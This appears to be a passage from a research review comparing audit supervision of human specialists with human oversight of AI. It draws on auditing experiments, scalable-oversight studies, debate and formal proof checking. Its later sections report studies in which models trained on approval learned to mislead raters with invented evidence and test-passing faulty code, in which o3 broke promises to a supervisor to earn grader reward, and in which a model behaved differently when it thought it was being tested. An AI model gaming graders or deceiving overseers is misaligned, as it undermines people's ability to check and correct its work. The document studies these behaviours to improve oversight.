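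Auditors' reliance on a system also depends on how their firm describes it. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) had auditors assess a client's valuation of a patent, which differed from the value produced by the firm's algorithm. Some auditors read that the algorithm learned from new information, and others read that it was static. When the economic outlook made an important input very uncertain, auditors proposed larger adjustments with the learning algorithm than with the static one. Greater uncertainty reduced adjustments when the algorithm was static, but the researchers found no such effect for the learning one.

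In a second experiment, people with business degrees played accounting managers and made their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's. They too relied more on the learning algorithm when uncertainty was high, apparently because they trusted it more. The study has since appeared in *The Accounting Review*. Ulla told Gies Business (2025), her business school, that the way a firm describes a system can significantly affect how people rely on it.

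Firms could use this to reduce aversion, but the word "learning" describes how a system works, not how often it is right. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from unusual data. Auditors who trust a system more because of the label are like those who trusted a valuer more because he sat on a charity board, although adaptability is at least relevant to the task.

Firms could also give auditors some control over the AI system. *Control Issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) studied how providing input to an AI system affects auditors' reliance on it. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) cites that study among the evidence for algorithm aversion. But letting auditors provide input could make the system less independent. Audit teams already edit specialists' memos to fit their own view, and a team that chooses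 a system's inputs can get the answer it wants without editing anything.

### Experienced auditors and unfamiliar skills

An auditor may also resist AI for personal reasons. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with very experienced auditors, who mostly ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. Each auditor then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills before judging a client's aggressive discount rate. A human valuation specialist always pointed out that the rate was aggressive, but how much the specialist had relied on AI varied.

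Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist was less competent, although the qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. In a second experiment, auditors who had written about their strengths gave more weight to advice that relied on AI than a neutral group did.

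Peecher and colleagues conclude that people who appear averse to algorithms may be protecting their self-regard. This would explain why more training could backfire if it mainly reminds people of what they lack. But the specialist's advice was good in every version of the experiments, so they can't show whether the exercise made auditors better at judging advice or just more willing to accept it. A firm would want to know which before using the exercise on auditors whose AI tools sometimes make mistakes.

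### Which way the error runs now

The other experiments have the same limitation. In the studies by Commerford and colleagues, Commerford and Holman, and Ulla and Commerford, the AI evidence gave auditors a reason to challenge the client, and the researchers treated smaller adjustments as a sign of too little reliance. Because they did not vary whether the system was right, the studies could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

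The participants also read about imagined AI systems rather than using real ones. Receiving a number from "Amadeus" is quite different from working with a language model that writes a fluent memo and answers follow-up questions. Familiarity with AI may also have changed how much auditors rely on it, though the direction is hard to predict. Commerford and colleagues expected that auditors might rely on AI more as the novelty wore off, but noted earlier findings that people trust an algorithm most before they have seen it make a mistake.

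Holmstrom and Peters have designed two experiments in which auditors actually use generative AI. Some participants would work on a bank's loan-loss allowance themselves, and others would prompt an AI system to do it. The first experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation afterwards, and the second would measure how well more senior auditors perform on a later task. Holmstrom and Peters predict that handing the allowance to AI makes auditors less motivated and therefore worse at the later task. The paper is a proposal and contains no results. It also concerns a different danger from over-reliance, since an auditor could be right to accept the AI's work on the allowance and still do worse on the next task.

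There is some evidence that auditors trust older kinds of software too much. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' judgments depended on how sophisticated they thought a data-analysis tool was. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had paid too little attention to signs of a misstatement. This is one of the easier remedies because a supervisor can express that concern without understanding the tool.

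Regulators and firms also worry about over-reliance. According to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025), the regulator's then acting chair, Botic, warned that relying too much on AI could threaten auditors' scepticism and judgment. PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* lists over-dependence by employees as a risk for businesses in general, and adds that changing incentives may force employees into it. In a survey by the software company Caseware, which Peecher and colleagues cite, 88% of auditors thought AI tools could undermine professional judgment. The survey measured what auditors fear, though, and those who fear over-reliance may still rely on AI too much.

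The experiments on professional auditors therefore point mainly to under-reliance, but they don't establish how auditors treat a language model that is wrong. Over-reliance is well documented among people without professional training, and the fact that auditors once discounted Amadeus doesn't show that they are immune to it.

Both errors may also occur in the same audit. Acting on an AI finding that contradicts the client means more work and an awkward conversation, so an auditor has a motive to discount it. Accepting an AI summary of a long document saves work, so the auditor has a motive to trust it. If convenience drives these decisions, auditors will rely too little on AI that finds problems and too much on AI that finds none. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could use one system that sometimes supports the client and sometimes contradicts it, and is wrong half the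 time in each case.

### Who reviews the machine's work

Audit firms and regulators agree that a person has to remain responsible. PwC's *Experience beyond numbers* describes professionals as directing, supervising and reviewing AI-assisted work. *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 23 September 2026) reported that the firm was expanding its use of AI while keeping controls on it. In a statement published by the Center for Audit Quality, Deloitte describes technology as an aid that does not replace professional judgment. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 22 September 2026).

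These principles leave open what the person should check. The US rules on specialists don't answer that question, because they define a specialist as a person or a firm. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of public letters have pressed the PCAOB to make AI a priority.

Britain's regulator, the FRC, is more specific. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models and "agentic" systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The FRC warns that an AI tool's output may be wrong, that auditors may misuse correct output, and that a firm's methods may allow more reliance on a tool than auditing standards permit.

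Some of its examples closely resemble failures with human specialists. A tool that assesses each of a client's controls separately and adds up the results may miss a weakness the controls share, much as auditors missed the combined bias in Black Bear's assumptions. Another tool searches contracts for leases, and an auditor may mistake its output for a full summary of the contracts and miss other obligations. Miller Energy misused its engineers' report in much the same way.

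The FRC wants reviewers to be competent enough to spot errors in the output, which for some tools means having specialist expertise. A firm that uses an AI valuation system may therefore still need valuers. The FRC also suggests that reviewers form their own view of some or all of the output, for example by listing the client's main risks themselves and comparing their list with the system's. It doesn't say whether reviewers should write their list before or after seeing the system's, but the gross profit experiment suggests that they should write it before.

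For agentic systems, the FRC adds control points, where a person checks intermediate results or decides whether the system may continue. Early checks matter because a small error in one step can grow as later steps build on it. But a person who approves each step without understanding the purpose of the task will catch few errors.

How much review a tool needs depends partly on how well it performed when the firm tested it. The FRC illustrates this with two imaginary tools. The first summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings and points out matters relevant to the audit. The auditor still has to read the minutes, because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough for the auditor to skip them. Reading the minutes limits the time saved, but it is the surest way to catch an omission, which the auditor can't see from the summary alone.

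The second tool reads a client's sales contracts, scores each for the risk that the client has recorded revenue wrongly, and selects the riskiest for auditors to test. The auditor checks only that the selection fits their understanding of the client, without reviewing each contract's score. Specialists write the prompts and the firm tests them, so an audit team has less room to influence the result. The tool also refers uncertain cases to a person.

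That last safeguard is weakest when it matters most, because language models can be confidently wrong, as the FRC warns. If the tool gives a risky contract a low score without flagging any uncertainty, nobody reads that contract by default. The FRC's imaginary firm relies on testing the tool in advance with varied contracts, and on auditors noticing signs of a wider problem as they work.

A random check would make such a problem easier to notice. Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts, 50 of them with errors, and the tool selects 100 for testing. A good tool might select 45 of the 50 and a poor one 25, but auditors who test only the selected contracts would find plenty of errors either way. If they also tested 60 of the other 900 at random, they would have a 29% chance of finding at least one missed error with the good tool and an 83% chance with the poor one. This would require only the skills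 they already use to test the selected contracts.

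## When people judge answers from a stronger AI

Trained auditors discounted AI evidence in experiments where that evidence was always sound. Researchers in scalable oversight usually ask questions with known answers, use a model that gets some of them wrong, and count how often people agree with it when it is right and when it is wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments of this kind. In both, the model was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 75%. Every other score depends on what people did with those answers:

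accuracy = 75% − right answers rejected + wrong answers corrected

Both are shares of all the questions. Checking the model's answers beats copying them only if people correct more answers than they spoil.

### Questioning the model

The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. Participants first answered alone, then questioned the model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to look anything up. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument by the model for each answer.

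The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to it, but they would have done significantly better by copying the answers it gave when asked directly.

When the model's direct answer was right, participants answered correctly about 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 38% of the time (72 of 192). Across all questions, they rejected a right answer about 13% of the time and corrected a wrong one about 9% of the time. They relied on the model too much on some questions and too little on others, which can't be seen from their overall accuracy of 71%.

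The 72 corrections also overstate how well people can catch a model's mistakes. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one earlier. Twelve more came from slips, outside help, prior knowledge or luck. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the wrong answers, and it would probably expose fewer from a model that is consistently wrong or has learned to please its judge.

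People's doubts were still somewhat informative. When participants did not side with the model's direct answer, that answer was wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 25% overall. A 40% error rate is too low to justify overruling the model, but it could be enough to justify checking the answer again.

Reading arguments for both answers resembles recording evidence for and against a client's assumption, which helped auditors evaluate a biased estimate. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants who read both arguments scored 73% and those who read none scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Reading the arguments also made people less confident in the model overall. Since the model was usually right,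 their probability estimates were less accurate on average than those of the other participants.

### Checking the answer online

Participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had no source other than the model. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each one, they read a long answer by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI.

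Half of them also received research guidance from the same model, written as six questions to look into. One item, for example, was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The model's main suggestion was to look up exactly what each of the two candidate verbs means.

| What participants had | Right answers |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Nothing | 55% |
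| A conversation with the model | 69% |
| Arguments for both answers, then a conversation | 73% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| The model's answer, then online research | 74% |
| The model's answer and guidance, then online research | 73% |
| **Copying the model, in either experiment** | 75% |

After twenty minutes of research on each question, people were about as accurate as if they had copied the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues chart accuracy separately for right and wrong model answers without giving the numbers, but overall accuracy limits what they can be. For example, if participants without guidance accepted 90% of the right answers, they corrected about a quarter of the wrong ones. Guidance made no significant difference on the questions the model got wrong.

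Participants also stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right before seeing the model's answer, after reading it and after their research. Research made them more confident in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though the increase was smaller when it was wrong. This happened in both groups, and among later participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

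The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Participants' explanations support this. Several treated finding nothing against the model's answer as a reason to believe it. One, who had understood little of a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Auditors who match a client's contracts to a spreadsheet risk the same mistake. A long answer contains many true statements, and confirming them does little to help find the step where the reasoning fails.

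But bias may not be the whole explanation. The model got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and it had learned largely from the kind of text people find online. The web may have been misleading on those 12 questions. If so, even an unbiased researcher could have become more confident in the wrong answer. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning some people to do their research before seeing the model's answer.

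The ten people who worked without AI come closest to such a group, but the researchers added them later and did not assign them at random. Their average of 73% was about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer first may have pulled everyone in the main experiment towards it, including the best participants. If so, second opinions would also be less useful, as with two auditors whose errors are correlated.

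The guidance seems to have made people doubt the wrong things. Those who received it moved less towards the model's answer than the others did when it was right, and just as far when it was wrong. A model that can't identify its own mistakes is poorly placed to direct people to them. Experts who reviewed its suggestions for the 12 questions it had missed thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

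The version presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, is *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). It stresses that these results concern simple methods and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

These results are gloomier than those in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), where people who talked to a model while answering two sets of difficult questions did better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues thought tactics such as cross-examining the model had contributed to this.

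A much simpler tactic could produce the same result. Suppose a person taking a 100-question exam with four options per question knows 30 of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring about 48. A model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, they score 30 + 49 = 79, well above what either scores alone, without ever examining the model's reasoning. If a later model also knows those 30 answers, the person adds nothing.

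Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the original transcripts for signs of cross-examination. On the factual exam questions, participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the study with a stronger model showed a larger gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one might have expected longer conversations to lead to right answers more often.

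But people also talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if every message helped. The reanalysis therefore makes the simple tactic plausible but doesn't show how much of the gain it explains. The tactic also can't explain the results from the other half of the original study, in which participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They couldn't have known those answers beforehand, and conversation length made no difference. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the tactic probably contributed to the results on the factual questions.

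### The model's two best answers

The models in these experiments are now more than three years old. The stronger the model, the harder it is for people to score higher than they would by copying its answers. If a model were right 95% of the time and people treated its answers as they did in the first experiment, they would score about 80%, compared with 95% if they always copied it. They would probably copy a better model more often, but then they would also correct fewer of its mistakes.

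Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people alongside GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. They looked for complementarity, meaning that people and an AI do better together than either does alone. Their 1,886 items covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, questions about long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. More than 420 people without special expertise supplied the human answers.

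On the items used for the final test, the model was right 69% of the time and people's majority answer was right 50% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained only about nine points over the model alone. The best rule the researchers tried, which used how confident each side was, gained 0.4 points, far too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when a person should take over if the model is often confidently wrong. On the deception items, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

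The researchers then tried to help people with the items on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the 122 items tested, but they would have scored 37.7% by copying the model's first choice.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Items the model got right were fewer than four in ten of the total but account for about two-thirds of the overall gain. People were mainly adopting correct suggestions rather than catching mistakes. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Offering an alternative evidently isn't enough to prevent this if people can see which answer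 the model ranks higher.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each item into about nine smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This helped with long texts, where the parts could stand alone, but failed on all 17 conversations about possible deception in that test. The model's smaller questions covered the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Auditors who check an estimate piece by piece can miss the main question in the same way.

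### Giving the judge a critic

The people in these studies mostly had to find the model's mistakes themselves. In a debate, another model helps by arguing the opposite side.

How well debate seems to work depends on what researchers compare it with. Earlier experiments often compared it with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Copying that adviser scores 50%, which is easy to beat. An adviser that argues for whatever answer it considers right is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten people whom a leading model advised this way.

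*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used the harder comparison, but all its judges were AI models. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

Debate improved the judges' decisions in three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, and they rejected hardly any more right ones. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

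In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. When successful judges reached the correct verdict with a critic present, they had checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of transcripts. One unsuccessful judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, apparently treating the critic's opinion as a substitute for checking. There were only five pairs, so these conditions are a promising hypothesis, not an established rule.

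A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. If that also holds for people, it is convenient, because a person's time costs much more than a model's. A single critique also resembles the specialist's caveat, which helped only some auditors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it (p = 0.03). On related topics it rose from 51% to 58%, an increase that may well be due to chance. The title's claim about weaker models is hard to reconcile with Elasky and colleagues' finding that three pairs did benefit, though the studies differ in their tasks and models. Improving on people's initial accuracy is also a low standard. Participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues improved by 16 points after talking to a single model and still did worse than they would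 have by copying its answers.

### Finding the flaw

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), also presented at AAAI, is a collection of long solutions designed to test separately whether a judge can tell that a solution is flawed and whether they can identify the flaw. The solutions address problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields, and experts have marked the errors in them.

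The researchers mainly tested AI models, with some human experts for comparison. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at saying whether a solution contained an error, but worse at identifying the error. On flawed answers to medical exam questions, the best model identified the error 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The marked errors reflect the views of several clinicians, so in some cases the single clinician may have disagreed with them rather than missed the error. Even so, this clinician would have been a weak check on the model's work.

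The hardest cases were explanations that gave the right verdict on a piece of computer code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these cases and human experts in 26%, though the experts often disagreed about what was wrong. People probably look less hard for errors in an argument when they accept its conclusion.

A model rewarded in training for right answers with faulty reasoning may learn to repeat that reasoning. Tests of a judge's accuracy can also mislead, because someone who rejects wrong answers for looking untidy will do well until the model learns to write tidily.

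### What a known answer makes it possible to measure

AI researchers can separate over-reliance from under-reliance because they know which answers are right. Most audit experiments had to use a substitute.

| Experiment | What counted as good judgment | Was the right answer known? |
|---|---|---|
| Black Bear's goodwill | Asking for an adjustment, raising valid concerns | No, but two experts saw strong signs of a misstatement |
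| Shopping centres | Choosing a higher discount rate | No, the evidence was ambiguous |
| The bank's loans and "Amadeus" | Asking for a larger adjustment | No, but the firm's evidence supported one |
| Gross profit | Choosing the true cause of an error | Yes, the researchers had planted it |
| Recchia and colleagues | Thinking the right answer more likely | Yes |

None of the four audit experiments could measure false alarms. The AI experiments can, because they include right answers that people might reject by mistake. In the first experiment, people wrongly rejected right answers in more cases than they corrected wrong ones.

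*EduPanel* (2026) measured expert review more fully. Its researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings about equally often when the AI was right (17%) and when it was wrong (21%). The researchers take this as a sign that experts often notice a problem without changing their own rating, much as auditors saw bias without asking for an adjustment. But experts who notice that the AI is wrong may be right to keep their own ratings.

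Total accuracy can hide a change in how people or models judge. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI models checked whether work followed rules, and the evidence of any error was in plain view. Seeing a detailed record of how the work was done made some of them reject more correct work, though it did not make them miss more errors. Researchers who counted only missed errors would have thought the records harmless.

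However, Recchia and colleagues used questions with two options, one of them right, whereas a valuer may accept any discount rate from 9% to 12%. An experiment that marked 10% as correct and 9% as wrong would measure agreement with the experimenter. The participants also had no client to confront, so giving the right answer had no downside for them.

Audit researchers could get closer to a known answer by using old valuations of businesses that were sold soon afterwards, including some valuations that proved accurate. The sale price wouldn't prove that an earlier valuation was unreasonable, since conditions may have changed. But with enough cases, researchers could see whether reviewers challenged inaccurate valuations more often than accurate ones.

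## Where supervising AI differs from supervising specialists

Valuers learn their trade from teachers, exams and earlier clients, mostly before the audit team sees any of their work. But AI developers can train a model on the same judgments that should be used to check it. They can also copy the model, run it thousands of times and compare its answers, which nobody can do with a valuer. Some of these differences make supervision harder and others make it easier, so whether an audit finding applies to AI depends a good deal on the kind of work.

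### Training on the judge's approval

Developers usually train a model on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters like answers with quotations but rarely check whether the quotations are real, training rewards fake quotations too.

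Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Paid raters judged the models' output before and after training, and had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Their approval rose clearly after training, but the share of correct output barely changed.

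| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' errors before training | Raters' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. For the programs, Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Training produced faulty programs that passed such tests and were harder to read.

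The size of these effects is doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the model supplying the reward for story questions was never given the story. The model answering the questions was given only part of it, and in 86–88% of the examples that part lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups, without human raters, and they don't dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

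The flaw makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, where developers would try to give both models the whole story. But a grader that hasn't seen the story is a fair stand-in for a judge who can't tell what is true, the situation that worries scalable oversight researchers. In the corrected version, being right was the easier way to earn the reward, but that may not hold when a task is too hard for the judge.

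Newer evidence comes from a much stronger model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The grader in this case was an automated process that scores the model's output. The researchers trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

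The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Neither version had received the safety training that might reduce the effect. The result also concerns an automated grader, so applying it to human judges requires a further inference.

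Human specialists also adapt to whoever approves their work. Some valuers admitted stretching their inputs to spare the audit team a material difference. But others refused, and all of them had learned what a proper valuation is from sources other than the audit team. If approval has shaped most of what a model does on a task, the model may have no comparable standard.

This matters for the surface signs people use when they can't judge the work itself. AISI notes that non-experts can partly judge human experts by the tone and confidence of their messages, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Training a model on human approval would tend to make any such signal less reliable once raters respond to it. A valuation certificate is more reliable in this respect, because a valuer can't earn one by pleasing the audit team.

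### Shared errors, volume and liability

Suppose a group of audit firms needs 200 valuations and divides them among 20 valuers, each with a 10% chance of habitually choosing discount rates that are too low. On average, 20 of the valuations will be wrong. If a single model with the same 10% chance of this habit does all 200, the average is still 20, but either none of the valuations is wrong or all of them are. A reviewer could also spot one valuer's low rates by comparing them with those of the other 19, but comparing the model's rates with each other wouldn't reveal the problem because they would all be too low.

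One advantage of a shared error is that reviewers only have to find it once. If a reviewer recognises the habit in one valuation, the firms know to look for it in the other 199 and can correct the cause in one place. With 20 valuers, reviewers have to find each bad habit separately.

A related problem is that an AI can build on its own flawed work before people have had time to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, describing progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The error spread because the papers built on each other, not because the model repeated it. Human mathematicians also build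 on flawed papers, but other people usually have months to read the first one before the next appears.

Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts as fast as the model wrote them. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) reports that the average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If a mathematician needed a week to check each manuscript, which is optimistic for some of them, checking them all would take one person nearly 14 years. Audit teams also run short of time, but the valuer they supervise works at roughly human speed.

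A valuer who signs a careless report may lose clients, a certificate or a lawsuit. A model faces no such penalties, so the people who build or use it have to answer for its mistakes. When experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier mathematical work, a spokesperson said, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results" (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Scientific American, 2026).

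Replacing a human expert with an AI model doesn't change the auditor's responsibility for the opinion, because the auditor already has sole responsibility for it. It does remove the expert's fear of blame, which gave the expert a reason to be careful. But that fear can also make the expert's warnings less credible, because an auditor may dismiss a valuer's caveat as self-protection. The auditor would have less reason to suspect that motive in a model.

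### Calling a second expert

An audit firm that doubts one valuer can ask another, who will know most of the same things. A supervisor can't do this when a model works beyond what any person knows, as has already happened in parts of mathematics. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a paper from May 2026, describes an AI system that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Because the problems were open, no colleague could have supplied answers to compare with the system's.

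People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Mathematicians who failed for decades to prove a result can still follow a proof of it, given enough time. The gap that matters to a supervisor is therefore between the model's ability and people's ability to check its work. But checking a discount rate is about as hard as choosing one, because the reviewer has to weigh the same comparable companies and risks.

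People are still better than AI at much ordinary work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. A supervisor at Epoch can also consult a second expert on staff. The audit comparison fits best where the person responsible lacks the skill but somebody else has it.

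### Running the model again

An auditor may suspect that a valuer has stayed too close to the client's discount rate, but the valuer can't forget that rate and redo the work. With an AI model, the auditor can easily request the same valuation in three fresh sessions, one without the client's rate, one that gives it as 9% and one that gives it as 12%. The auditor can then measure the anchoring directly by comparing the rates the model uses.

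Højmark and colleagues used the same kind of comparison. Besides testing honesty, they tested whose preferences a model follows in trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each of four versions of o3, they trained 36 copies on documents with different combinations of preferences. This let them change one thing a model had learned and count how often its behaviour changed. Training on approval may make models harder to supervise, but researchers can measure that effect much better in a model than in a person.

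Repetition does little against an error that every run shares. The earlier formula for averaging two auditors' estimates, with a typical error of $12 million each and a correlation of r, extends to n estimates:

typical error of the average = 12 × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

With a correlation of 0.8, going from two estimates to 20 lowers the typical error only from $11.4 million to $10.8 million. Even with a million estimates, it would be $10.7 million. Running the model again shows how much its answers vary, and a supervisor should distrust answers that vary a lot, but answers that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

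Cases with known answers can reveal a shared error. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Twenty test cases would measure its accuracy only to within about 13 percentage points, while 2,000 would measure it to within about 1.3. A valuer might need a career to complete 2,000 valuations, but a model could do them in days. An audit firm could then know the model's error rate much more precisely than it knows any valuer's.

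Such a score shows how often to expect errors, but not which answers are wrong. It also helps only if the model works the same way on the test as on the real task. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a newer model, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test, and submitted the code that users would prefer. They picked the example by hand, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. A model that does whatever it expects a grader to reward will also pass any test that rewards the right behaviour. Valuers may take more care with files they know someone will check, but an auditor doesn't usually estimate their reliability from thousands of such files.

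### Work that carries its own check

For some work, a supervisor doesn't need to trust either the model or a second expert. Mathematicians and models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematics blog Xena. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign.

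A person still has to check that the code proves the right theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean and forgets to exclude zero has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

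In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a careless reader could assume that a manuscript's checked code covers its main theorem. That would be the same kind of mistake Miller Energy made when it took its engineers' answer to one question as the answer to another.

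Reading a theorem's statement is usually much easier than reading its proof, but not always. Axiom Math recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a branch of algebra. The definitions needed to understand its statement fill about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

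Running the check can also take more computing power than the checker has. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend one with 500 gigabytes. An auditor would feel uneasy about testing a client's figures on the client's own computer, but anyone else with a large enough machine can repeat the check of a mathematical proof.

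Computer-checked proofs also reduce how much people have to read, because they need only the statement. About 400 of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code at the time of Xena's count, so readers still had to check those proofs themselves.

A program can check only a small part of a valuation. It can confirm that $8 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) is $100 million, but not that 10% was the right discount rate. Most audit research concerns judgments like the choice of discount rate, so its findings are of little use for supervising a model that writes proofs a program can check. They are more relevant to research plans, forecasts and advice.

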